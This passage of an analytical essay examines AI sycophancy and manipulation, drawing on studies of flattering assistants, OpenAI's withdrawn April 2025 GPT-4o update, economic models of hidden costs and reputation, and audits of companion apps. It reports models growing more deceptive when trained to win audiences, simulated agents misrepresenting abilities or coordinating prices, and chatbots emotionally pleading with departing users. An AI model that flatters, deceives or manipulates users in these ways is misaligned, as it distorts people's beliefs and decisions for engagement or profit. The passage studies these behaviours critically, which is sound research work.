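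The three experiments fit a curve in which approval rises as an assistant goes from frank to mildly flattering, then levels off or falls. If so, a company could gain approval by making an unusually frank assistant more flattering, but would gain little or no approval by doing the same to the assistants already on sale. This reading is tentative because the experiments used very different tasks. Someone who has quarrelled with a partner may want more validation than someone who is forecasting share prices. Average ratings could also hide a minority who want far more flattery than everyone else.

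### Ratings from ordinary conversations

Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million everyday conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 and found that severe potential for disempowerment was rare. The most common severe form, in which a conversation could seriously distort the user's beliefs about reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. This risk most often arose because Claude validated what the user already believed, and seldom because it made something up. Moderate or severe potential for any form of disempowerment appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software.

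The researchers studied approval in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher rate of thumbs-up ratings than average. This was true whether the risk was to the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

Approval looked different where there were signs that the harm had actually happened. It stayed above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them, but fell well below average when they appeared to have acted on value judgements that were not their own, or to have sent messages Claude had written for them that did not reflect what they wanted to say. Some of these users wrote that they should have trusted their intuition, or that the message "wasn't me".

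The contrast fits the idea that manipulation earns approval only while users fail to notice it. Someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy doesn't know anything has gone wrong, while someone whose scripted message has ended a relationship finds out quickly. But the result is partly circular, because the researchers often identified the second kind of harm by the user's expressions of regret, and people who express regret are likely to give a poor rating. These cases would also leave out users who acted on a bad script and never came back to complain.

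The figures also come only from people who chose to give a rating, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more empowering answer. Disempowerment is more likely in long, personal conversations, and people may like those conversations without liking the disempowerment itself.

### How far this preference reaches the model

If users approve of flattery, the data that companies train on should contain that preference. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found that it does, but only weakly. Working at Meta, they examined three public datasets in which people had chosen between replies, and used a language model to grade how far each reply agreed with the user:

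| Dataset | Chosen reply agreed more | Both agreed equally | Chosen reply agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, from paid workers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena, from visitors to a site that compares models | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment, from people in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right, and agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophantic. When users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the datasets diverged. In Chatbot Arena, raters favored the more agreeable reply by 23.4 percentage points, while in Community Alignment they favored the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. What a model learns from human ratings therefore depends heavily on whom the company asks and how it words the question. If users are usually right,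 raters will have good reason to reward replies that agree with them, but training may still teach the model to agree with users whether or not they are right.

Preference models may also weaken the effect. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They had Claude write 32 replies to each of 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, then let the preference model pick the best from larger and larger samples. The share of disempowering replies among its picks hardly changed as the samples grew, so the preference model neither encouraged disempowerment much nor prevented it.

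Not all sycophancy comes from feedback, so a company's wish for approval is only one of several causes. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of openly available models at successive stages of training. Models that had learned only from text already shifted their answers towards a claim in the question, and they gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. They largely kept their earlier answers when a user merely objected, but every version with later training gave in more often. For some of these versions, the later training consisted only of imitating example responses, so the comparison doesn't show that ratings alone cause models to give in.

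### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of both practices is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's engineers prepared many candidate versions, picked the few that did best on measures of intelligence and safety, and tested those on a small share of users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred the replies of a version known inside the company as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

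The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and found it too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with exaggerated language. Accounts differ on how clearly anyone named the problem. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, though some felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off". Three employees told the newspaper that the team had set up a channel on the company's messaging system specifically to discuss sycophancy. In either case, managers had to weigh a few experts' impressions against favourable test results, and they decided to release the update.

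OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. The most vocal users complained immediately. ChatGPT was telling people they were geniuses, and when one user jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI later said the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

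OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an extra reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its pre-release checks did not include a sycophancy test, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

The episode supports much of the argument. Training on ratings made the model more flattering, though nobody at OpenAI intended this, and the more flattering model then did better in the A/B test. Managers gave more weight to the numbers than to a warning from their own staff. The reported rise in daily return suggests that flattery can increase use as well as ratings, at least briefly. But HH differed from the other candidates in more than its tone, and neither account gives the size of the rise or how much of it came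 from flattery.

However, many users noticed, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days even though it had performed well in the test. The company evidently did not put return visits above everything else. Users in an A/B test each see only their own conversations, but after the release people could compare absurd examples online, which probably helped them recognise the pattern. It is unclear whether the complaints reflected what most users thought, or whether the flattery would eventually have driven people away. HH was withdrawn too soon to show how it would have affected retention over months, let alone profit.

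The correction was also incomplete. OpenAI went back to a late-March version called GG, which had improved ChatGPT's mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The complaints therefore led OpenAI to remove the most obvious flattery, but a milder form remained the default.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases can't establish how often the model was to blame, but they show why an average can mislead. Later in 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be 560,000 people, but they would barely affect the result of an A/B test.

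### "Useful enough to come back to"

OpenAI gives a reasonable defence of measuring return visits. A spokesperson told the newspaper that the company looks at them because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". People stop using tools that don't work, and a company that ignored usage might keep making changes that its customers dislike.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* offers some support for this view, because in its experiment usefulness did more than flattery to make people want to come back. Participants who talked to GPT-5.2 were about 5 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again than those who talked to the older GPT-4o. Extra sycophancy had a much smaller effect, and made people slightly less likely to want the chatbot again. People also asked for AI help more often on tasks where they later found it useful, and on tasks that had a correct answer.

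But the defence works only if nothing else brings people back. HH had a higher daily return rate than its rivals, but OpenAI withdrew it, so the company did not take that rate as proof that HH was more useful. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the replies that people most wanted to return to also made them less willing to repair a relationship. And in a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may chat more, so this doesn't prove that heavy use did the harm, but it does show that heavy use is poor evidence of benefit.

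Return visits are probably a better guide to usefulness when people can quickly check the help they get, as with code. Someone who keeps coming back to discuss their marriage may be getting good advice, or may only be hearing that their partner is to blame, and the number of visits is the same in both cases. A company could learn more by asking people weeks later how the advice turned out, though this would be slower and more expensive than counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and many users would not reply. Sharma and colleagues recommend research on training that takes such long-term outcomes into account.

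### How training and testing have changed

After withdrawing HH, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release. It also said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good, and would give more weight to expert testers' impressions. GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. But commercial pressure continued. Some users wanted the warmer model back, and in October the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition and circulated a goal of raising daily users by 5 per cent. A year later, *Egy korszak véget ér*, an article on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, reported that OpenAI was putting more emphasis on getting ChatGPT to contradict users when they are wrong.

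Companies also train models on examples generated from written principles, and use AI judges to score replies. This reduces their dependence on users' ratings, but an AI judge can reward flattery too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement. They trained a small Llama model with judges that either emphasised or played down each value. After 1,000 training steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher when the judges emphasised the values than when they played them down. The effect is modest, especially since the researchers picked the values to produce it. Values picked at random had effects in both directions.

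Personalisation had a larger effect. When the same researchers placed a profile of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. OpenAI had also noticed that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that it generally did. A company that adds memory to make its assistant more useful could therefore increase flattery without changing how it trains the model.

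The tests themselves have improved. Many early ones counted how often a model agreed with a user or changed a correct answer, which can be misleading for two reasons. Agreement is sometimes right, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 test messages with notes on whether each claim deserved agreement. A model that rarely changes its answer may also just be more confident. Yao and colleagues separate confidence from influence by comparing the probabilities that a model gives to its own answer and to the one a user suggests:

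gap = log P(own answer) − log P(suggested answer)

push = gap before the suggestion − gap after it

A model switches to the answer a user suggests only if the suggestion reduces the gap between the two answers, measured in natural log-probability, by at least its original size. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 80 per cent and the wrong answer 10 per cent, a gap of 2.08. After a user suggests the wrong answer, the probabilities are 50 and 40 per cent, a gap of 0.22. The push is 1.86, which is smaller than the original gap, so the model keeps its answer. A less confident model that started at 60 and 30 per cent, a gap of 0.69, would have switched under the same push. A test that counted only changed answers would rate the first model as less sycophantic, although the user influenced both equally.

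Better tests have not yet brought a clear fall in sycophancy. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* tested 102 other models from 17 companies, including the leading ones available in September 2026, with the same 60 opening messages. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Sycophancy has shown no significant trend since 2024, which goes against the prediction that competition for approval makes models steadily more flattering. This also suggests that the reforms after April 2025 have done little to change this milder form of sycophancy, which users seem to like or at least tolerate.

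## Whether competition protects users or rewards exploiting them

Suppose an assistant flatters its users or works sponsors' products into its advice. A rival could offer an assistant that does neither, and advertise the difference. The rival wouldn't need good intentions, because if users are losing something, it can save them the loss and keep part of the saving as profit. People can try a new assistant within minutes, often for free, so the threat of losing users to a rival looks more serious for AI companies than for most businesses.

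The economist Carl Shapiro made the same argument in 1995 about manufacturers that sell equipment cheaply and then overcharge for parts and repairs. He reasoned that because such pricing is wasteful, an honest manufacturer could charge more for the equipment and less for what comes later, tell buyers that the total was lower, and share the savings with them. Gabaix and Laibson (2006) quote him in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* before disagreeing. Kling argued more broadly in his Econlib review that if businesses could exploit every weakness, the smartest thing would be to buy nothing, yet most purchases leave both sides better off.

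Akerlof and Shiller start from the same premise, that businesses seek profit, and reach the opposite conclusion. In a passage that Naked Capitalism (2015) quotes, they compare investors to shoppers choosing a checkout lane. Some investors will look for unusual profits from other people's weaknesses and pursue any they find. The result is a "phishing equilibrium", in which somebody has already taken every such opportunity. One of their examples is Cinnabon, a bakery chain that places its shops where travellers will smell the cinnamon rolls. They argue that if Cinnabon hadn't done this, someone else would eventually have had a similar idea. On this view, shaming or closing one manipulative company does little good, because the opportunity remains.

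But by the same reasoning, if users would pay to escape manipulation, a company can also profit by offering them an honest product. The equilibrium argument therefore predicts exploitation only where nobody can earn more by curing a weakness than by exploiting it, and, as Kling complained, it doesn't identify where that is.

Akerlof's own example of harmful competition, which he gave to the IMF, is credit rating agencies. They built up good reputations over almost a century, when the firms that sought ratings wanted them to be accurate. Once finance became more competitive, an agency that gave low ratings lost business, so the agencies overrated mortgage securities, and investors who relied on the ratings suffered. Kling disputes part of this account because many banks kept the securities they had created and had apparently fooled themselves. Even so, the example suggests that competition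 serves whoever chooses the supplier. AI companies competing to handle an airline's complaints would therefore try to please the airline.

### Why teaching users may win an honest company nothing

Gabaix and Laibson explain how exploitation can survive even when customers choose for themselves and advertising is free. They study hidden costs, which are charges or harms that some buyers overlook when choosing a product. Printer ink is a standard example. Over a printer's life, the ink can cost ten times as much as the printer, but in one survey only 3 per cent of owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought their printer.

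Suppose a service costs $10 per user to provide. Half the users overlook a hidden charge of $6, and the other half avoid it with $1 worth of effort, such as changing a setting. The company collects an average of $3 per user in hidden charges, so competition pushes the visible price down to $7.

| Customer | Visible price | Hidden charge or effort | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware user of the deceptive service | $7 | $6 | $13 |
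| Aware user of the deceptive service | $7 | $1 | $8 |
| Any user of an honest service | $10 | none | $10 |

If an honest rival warns everyone about the charge, a previously unaware user can save $3 by switching to the rival or $5 by staying and avoiding the charge. The warning helps the user and costs the deceptive company money, but it brings the rival no customers. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". The deceptive company would like to get rid of its aware users, who pay $7 for a service that costs $10 to provide, but it can't without also losing the unaware ones.

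The hidden charge survives in their model if

α > e / p̄

where α is the share of users who are unaware, e is the cost of avoiding the charge, and p̄ is the charge itself. In the example, one half is greater than one sixth. If avoiding the charge took $4 of effort, aware users would pay $11 in total and the honest company would win them. It would also win them if only a tenth of users were unaware, because the discount would shrink to 60 cents and aware users would pay $10.40. So an honest company has little to gain from teaching people when most are ignorant, and more to gain once most of them already know. Consumer magazines and journalists could bring a market to that point, though Gabaix and Laibson warn that such educators may lack money or have reasons to give bad advice.

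The outcome also depends on how quickly users learn. Suppose the $6 charge and the $1 of effort recur every month of a one-year contract. If unaware users take six months to learn, they pay $36 each in hidden charges, which funds an average discount of $18. Avoiding the charge takes aware users $12 of effort over the year, so they still save $6 overall. If unaware users learn after three months, the discount is only $9, which is less than the effort is worth, and an honest company can attract everyone who understands the charge. The break-even point is four months. Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that bank customers learn to avoid fees, but expect companies to keep inventing new ones.

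### When an honest company wins

The curse depends on informed users having a cheap way to avoid the hidden cost while keeping the product. Suppose instead that no user can avoid the harm, which earns the company $6 per user and costs each user $9. Competition cuts the visible price to $4, but the harm brings each user's total cost to $13. An honest company that charges $10 would save each customer $3, so it gains customers by telling users about the harm.

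That $3 is how much more the user loses than the company gains. If the harm cost users exactly the $6 that it earned the company, their total cost would be $10 with either company. The honest company couldn't offer them a better deal, but they also wouldn't be losing anything overall. Honest competition is therefore most promising against manipulation that is hard to avoid and costs users more than it earns the company.

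This example assumes that competition can keep lowering the visible price, and many assistants are already free. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka (2017), in *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception*, study markets where the visible price has a floor. In their model, nobody who buys the product can avoid the hidden charge, and any company can reveal everyone's charges at no cost. A company keeps quiet if

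s(f + a − c) ≥ v − u − c

The left side is what the firm earns by hiding the charge. It equals s(f + a − c), where s is the firm's market share, f is the floor price, a is the hidden charge and c is the running cost. The right side is the most the firm could earn by revealing the charges and winning the whole market. There, v − u is how much more the product is worth to informed users than their best alternative.

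Suppose a free assistant costs $2 per user to run and takes $6 in hidden charges. Four equal companies split the $4 profit, so each earns $1 for every user in the market. If informed users would pay $2.50 for the assistant, an honest company could earn at most 50 cents per user, so all four keep the charges hidden. With ten companies, each earns only 40 cents by hiding the charges, and one of them would do better by revealing them. More competition protects users in this case. But if informed users would pay less than the $2 running cost, no number of competitors helps, because an honest company couldn't sell the assistant at a profit.

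Heidhues and colleagues conclude that deception is more reliably profitable for bad products than for good ones. A general assistant that people find valuable is therefore probably less likely to be sold deceptively than an app that few would use if they understood its effects. A price of zero also limits competition less than the model assumes, since AI companies can pass hidden income back to users through better models or higher usage limits.

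A good alternative doesn't guarantee that anyone will expose the bad product, because sellers of the alternative gain from educating the public only if they profit from the customers they attract. Heidhues and colleagues argue that fierce competition among cheap index funds leaves them little reason to pay for educating investors, although specialists such as Vanguard do some. Similarly, an honest AI company would need an advantage that its rivals couldn't copy as soon as it had warned their users.

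Competition can even make the problem worse when buyers focus on the visible price. *Excessive Competition for Headline Prices*, by Inderst and Obradovits, models companies that respond by lowering quality. In their model, effective consumer protection gives high-quality companies enough reason to expose hidden charges, but stronger competition alone does not.

### Which case AI manipulation resembles

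An assistant can manipulate users in ways that fit either model. The classification below is a judgement, since nobody appears to have measured how badly these harms affect users or how much money or effort it takes to avoid them.

| Form of manipulation | What an informed user can do | What an honest rival gains by warning people |
|---|---|---|
| Steering towards sponsored products | Ask for a comparison table or check other shops | Little, because users can keep the free service and avoid the steering |
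| Flattery | Ask for criticism or discount the praise | Little if discounting is easy, more if users find it tiring |
| Compulsive use | Set limits, which may not work | A lot, if users want to stop and the rival can help |
| A slant that users can't detect in any particular answer | Stop relying on the assistant for that subject | A lot, if the rival can prove that its own answers are free of slant |

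Sponsored recommendations are the closest parallel to the printer example. People who follow them help pay for a free assistant, and people who ignore them use it at the others' expense. Flattery creates no such subsidy because it earns the company nothing directly. Experienced users may also already discount it. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, talking to an ordinary assistant narrowed the gap between opposing decisions more among people who used AI at least weekly than among those who used it less. This fits the idea that frequent users had learned to discount the assistant's agreement, although they may differ from others in many ways.

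A rival can also expose a fee more easily than a slanted answer, because anyone can check a fee. Users can't easily check an AI company's claim that its advice is unbiased, and a dishonest company can make the same claim. So although theory suggests that undetectable slant should be a good target for an honest rival, it is also where the rival will find it hardest to convince anyone.

The optimistic result of Collina and colleagues depends on the companies' biases cancelling out, as rival drug companies' biases can. But if every AI company wants users to chat for longer than is good for them, any weighted average of the companies' interests contains the same bias. Users then need at least one company that earns money in a different way.

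### Moloch's Bargain

The best-known experiment on competition between AI models suggests that training them to win makes them less honest. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over customers, voters and readers. The title refers to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander that uses the god Moloch as a symbol of competition in which everyone sacrifices something they value to keep up.

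For each product, election candidate or news article, a model wrote two competing messages. GPT-4o-mini played 20 characters, each of which chose between them. El and Zou trained the model to imitate the message that most characters preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it. A second method also trained it to predict the characters' comments. They tested the trained models against the originals on 1,024 new items in each setting, and used GPT-4o to check the messages for harmful content.

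The table shows results for the two methods in order. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55 per cent of its contests with the original. The deception figures count misleading sales pitches, as well as election speeches and social media posts containing numbers that were not in the source material.

| Setting and model | Gain in win rate, in points | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
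|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.4% and 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 6.3 and 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.4% and 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 2.4 and 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.0% and 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.2 and 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% and 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 5.4 and 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.0% and 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.8 and 2.4 | 7.8% | 6.6% and 5.5% |

Populist language in the election speeches and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts also became more common. All this happened even though the instructions required the models to stay faithful to the facts. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. In another, it changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

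The evidence that deception caused the gains is much weaker. Qwen made up to 57 per cent more misleading sales pitches, yet its sales barely rose. Llama won more readers while inventing fewer numbers. Llama's misleading pitches also increased too little to explain its success in sales. With the second training method, they rose from about 23 to 27 in 1,024. Even if each extra one had turned a certain loss into a certain win, they would have added only 0.3 points to its win rate, which rose by 5.9. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, such as livelier writing.

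The paper's summary makes the trade-off look clearer than it was. It pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in "sales" with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but those numbers come from different training methods, and its election figures combine results from different models. El and Zou compared the original models with versions trained by each method, but not with a model trained on randomly chosen messages. That comparison would have shown how much of the change came from competition and how much from further training of any kind.

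Their results changed with the audience. The first audience consisted of characters described in short biographies, some of them from films, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with lists of age, sex, education, income and location, the models still learned to win. Misleading sales pitches and populist language still increased, by an average of 18 and 19 per cent respectively. But invented numbers in election speeches did not increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

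A test with people supports the claim that the models learned something useful to sellers. In 925 choices between product descriptions, 38 participants preferred the trained Llama's version 56 per cent of the time, close to the result with simulated customers. However, neither the participants nor the simulated customers received a product, so they couldn't discover a false claim. The simulated customers also had to choose one of the two messages, and no seller could lose a returning customer. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalise fabrications, but their experiment covers only the part of competition that rewards a good pitch.

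Later simulations share this limit. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), AI agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions as they gained experience. They increasingly misrepresented what they could do, which won them more contracts, but the paper acknowledges that the simulation may not capture the effects of reputation over time. In simulated bargaining, *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found strategic deception among agents, some of which the researchers had trained further. AI might also weaken competition. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes work by Tian in which one model gave strategic advice to two sellers, who used it to coordinate their prices.

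Flattery, at least, has shown no upward trend in actual products since 2024, although these simulations might lead one to expect products to get steadily worse. All the other models tested for *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* were less sycophantic than the version that the researchers had deliberately made more flattering, so companies could sell more flattering assistants than they do. The paper suggests that companies have already settled near the level of flattery users prefer. If so, competition keeps flattery from rising but also gives companies no reason to reduce it.

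### Code Orange and Code Red

In late 2025, competition pushed OpenAI in two directions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told all employees in a "Code Orange" message that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo listed several goals, including a 5 per cent increase in daily users by the end of the year.

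This is close to what the pessimistic argument predicts. A company made its product less validating, some users liked it less, and competition made their displeasure more damaging to the company. The same month, Altman said that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company moved to offer a choice of personalities and allow erotic conversations for adults. But a target for daily users doesn't determine how a company reaches it. Users attracted by faster and more accurate answers would count as much as those attracted by warmer ones, and the published accounts don't establish which changes, if any, the target caused.

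On 1 December, Altman declared a "Code Red". According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), he told staff to delay work on advertising and AI agents in order to improve ChatGPT. TechRadar's *Sam Altman declares a ‘code red’ for ChatGPT as Gemini usage surges* lists the priorities as speed, reliability and more personalisation. eWeek's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button as Sam Altman Declares ‘Code Red’* gives Google's Gemini as the main cause. It reports that Gemini had beaten OpenAI's models on various benchmarks and grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October. Visits to ChatGPT fell to 5.84 billion in November, their second monthly decline of the year, according to Fortune (2025).

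So competition led OpenAI to delay advertising, a source of conflicts of interest, and work on quality. The delay was short, since the company announced its first ad tests in January. Still, the two episodes suggest that competition increases the pressure on companies to address whatever users notice and respond to, which included a colder tone in October and a rival's better results in December.

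### Ad-free assistants and measurable quality

Anthropic, which has promised to keep Claude free of advertising, is the nearest thing in the current market to Shapiro's honest manufacturer. No published data appear to isolate the promise's effect on sales. Growth in Claude's use wouldn't be enough to show an effect, because customers may choose Claude for its abilities. OpenAI introduced ads gradually, so Anthropic could estimate the effect by comparing new Claude subscriptions in countries where ChatGPT had begun showing ads with those in similar countries where it hadn't, before and after each launch.

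The theory of hidden costs gives some reason to expect a campaign about the dangers of advertising to have a modest effect. Someone who learns that ads might distort an assistant's advice can pay for an ad-free rival, or keep using the free assistant and ignore the ads. The second option costs less, so the campaign could make ChatGPT users more careful but bring Anthropic few new customers. It should work better on people who doubt they could spot a distorted answer or don't want to spend effort watching for one.

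Companies that compete honestly are more likely to succeed where buyers can measure what they get. A software company can give several models the same programming tasks, count the errors and compare the costs. If a model flatters the programmers but writes code that fails, the results will show it. Business buyers also spend enough to make such tests worthwhile. AI Productivity, a trade site, reports that Claude has made significant gains among business customers and that openly available models have become good enough for some buyers to stop paying OpenAI. But buyers punish only the flaws they measure. A coding test won't show whether a model gives employees slanted advice about which software to buy, and an employer may not care whether it flatters them.

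### Memory and the cost of leaving

Even users who know about a better assistant may stay with their current one, because it remembers their job, family and preferences, which they would have to explain again to a new one. Suppose that teaching a new assistant these things takes someone an extra 20 minutes a week for nine weeks. That is three hours, or $45 if they value their time at $15 an hour. If an honest rival is worth $3 a month more to them, they will need 15 months to recover the $45. Unless the rival's advantage is larger, or the user expects to stay with it for longer than that, the existing company can keep them despite its worse advice.

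Companies have an obvious interest in making it harder to switch. AI Productivity describes, second-hand, an internal OpenAI memo which argued that people could switch between AI tools too easily and that the company needed features and integrations rivals couldn't simply copy. The site presents this mainly as a strategy for business customers. The personalisation Altman called for in his Code Red memo could also discourage consumers from switching, whether or not he intended it, because an assistant that remembers its users is both more useful and harder to leave.

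Even with switching costs, companies that expect to earn money from loyal users later have a reason to compete hard for them at the start, with free trials or generous limits. But as with the discount funded by hidden charges, the user gets a good deal on what they can see when they choose, and the company recovers the money afterwards.

Personalisation could also strengthen competition. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the work of Collina and colleagues to a market with many different users. If companies can adapt their assistants to each person, and the companies' biases offset one another in the right way for every user, each user can do as well as with a fully aligned assistant. Companies then have to compete for each person rather than for the average customer. That benefit depends on people being able to switch companies, which becomes harder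 as one company's assistant learns more about them than its rivals' assistants do.

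## Reputation, departing customers and legal liability

The harder it is for users to switch, the less a company risks by treating them badly. But no company can count on keeping every user, and each one who leaves costs it years of possible income. Klein and Leffler worked out when the threat of losing repeat business is enough to keep a seller honest in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981).

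They wanted to isolate the effect of lost customers, so they assumed away every other reason for honesty. In their model, no court enforces promises, managers place no value on honesty for its own sake, and buyers can't judge quality until after they have paid. But if a company cheats one buyer, all buyers know before their next purchase, and they never again buy anything from that company that they can't check in advance.

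Word of mouth alone isn't enough to keep a company honest, even if every buyer hears about every deception. If competition pushes the price of a good product down to what it costs to make, the company earns no profit from honest sales and loses nothing when customers leave. It will then sell a cheap product as a good one for a one-time gain. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay more than the cheap product is worth, so nobody makes the good one. Honesty requires a price somewhat above cost, so that the company has future profits to lose if it cheats.

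In their model, a company stays honest if

C / H < (1 + r) / r

where H is the profit from one period of honest selling, C is the profit from a single period of cheating, and r is the interest rate per period. If people buy once a year and the interest rate is 5 per cent, the right-hand side is 21. Cheating then pays only if one year of it earns more than 21 times an honest year's profit. That sounds like ample protection, but if H is close to zero, almost any gain from cheating is large enough.

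Competition therefore has a drawback that it didn't have in the model of Heidhues and colleagues, where having many rivals could make it worthwhile to expose hidden charges. Here, competition also reduces the profit margin that makes customers worth keeping. A company's decision depends on the margin it expects in future. OpenAI has been losing money, but its investors hope for very large profits later, so it has much more to protect than an app with no such prospects.

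Klein and Leffler add that a company can spend on assets that would become worthless if it lost its reputation, such as brand advertising, to show that it has something to lose. AI companies spend heavily on computing equipment, which they could still sell if they lost their reputations, so their largest investments may reassure users less than one would expect from the amounts spent.

### The chance of being found out

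A user who yields a margin of $1 a year indefinitely is worth $20 today at 5 per cent interest. If cheating gains the company $2 per user and exposure would cost it the full $20, the expected loss is $20 multiplied by the chance of exposure. Cheating pays whenever that chance is below 10 per cent.

In practice, a user who notices manipulation costs the company only that user's business, and only if the user leaves. Public exposure can also drive away people who noticed nothing. Ignoring the small overlap between the two groups, manipulation pays if

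g > (q·a + p·b) × m

Here g is the gain per user and m is the future margin per user. A share q of users notice, and a share a of those leave. The chance of public exposure is p, and a share b of all users leave if it happens.

Suppose that 20 per cent of users notice, roughly the same share as did under open persuasion in the book-shopping experiment, and that a quarter of those who notice leave. That costs the company an average of $1 per user. A 10 per cent chance of a scandal that drives away a fifth of all users adds 40 cents. The total is $1.40, so a trick that earns $2 per user is still profitable. If the scandal would drive away half of all users, the total rises to $2 and the company only breaks even.

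Researchers, journalists, courts and users can each discover different things about a product. A researcher can open new accounts and count how often the product does something, but those accounts won't show how it responds to someone who has used it for a year. Journalists can find people who came to harm and employees who are willing to talk. Courts can order a company to hand over internal documents, which may reveal what managers knew, but usually only after somebody has suffered enough to sue. Users rarely see a pattern on their own, but they may when they compare replies online.

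Klein and Leffler acknowledge that cheating becomes more tempting if news of it spreads poorly, if buyers forget, or if new, uninformed customers keep arriving. They also assume that buyers know which company sold them the product, since otherwise one seller's dishonesty hurts the whole industry. That assumption is doubtful for AI. When a shop's AI assistant runs on another company's model and gives slanted advice, the customer may blame the shop, the model's maker or chatbots in general. Klein and Leffler also assume that a disgraced company can't start again under a new name, but the maker of a small app can do so fairly easily.

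### Companion apps that plead with departing users

Companion apps offer chatbots that act as a friend, a romantic partner or a fictional character. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how these chatbots respond when a user says goodbye. They measured both how much longer the user stays and how this might later harm the company, so theirs is probably the closest published study to a test of the repeat-business argument on manipulative AI.

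The researchers first confirmed that people say goodbye to software. Across three sets of conversations, between 11 and 23 per cent contained a farewell, and the share rose above half among some of the longest conversations. An app can use a farewell to detect when it is about to lose the user's attention.

The researchers then audited six popular apps, testing 200 goodbyes on each. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot before saying it was leaving. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. PolyBuzz's replies were manipulative 59 per cent of the time, Talkie's 57, Replika's 31, Character.AI's 26.5 and Chai's 13.5. Flourish, a wellness app, produced no manipulative replies. The paper's headline figure of 37 per cent is the average for the other five apps. With Flourish included, the average is 31 per cent.

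Flourish belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a social purpose, and it had no paid extras when the researchers tested it. Its record shows that a companion app can let users leave without pleading. It also fits the idea that the other apps plead because of how they make money, but six apps are too few to establish that. Chai, which carried ads, was manipulative less than half as often as Replika, which had none. The audit also could not show whether anyone at these companies had asked for such replies, and a model may have learned from fiction how a clingy lover talks.

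In the main experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and then said goodbye. They received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones taken from the audit, and could stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a short goodbye exchange from an invented app. They rated from 0 to 100 whether they would stop using it, whether they would speak badly of it, and whether the company should be liable. The table combines the two experiments. Asterisks mark ratings significantly higher than those for the neutral reply.

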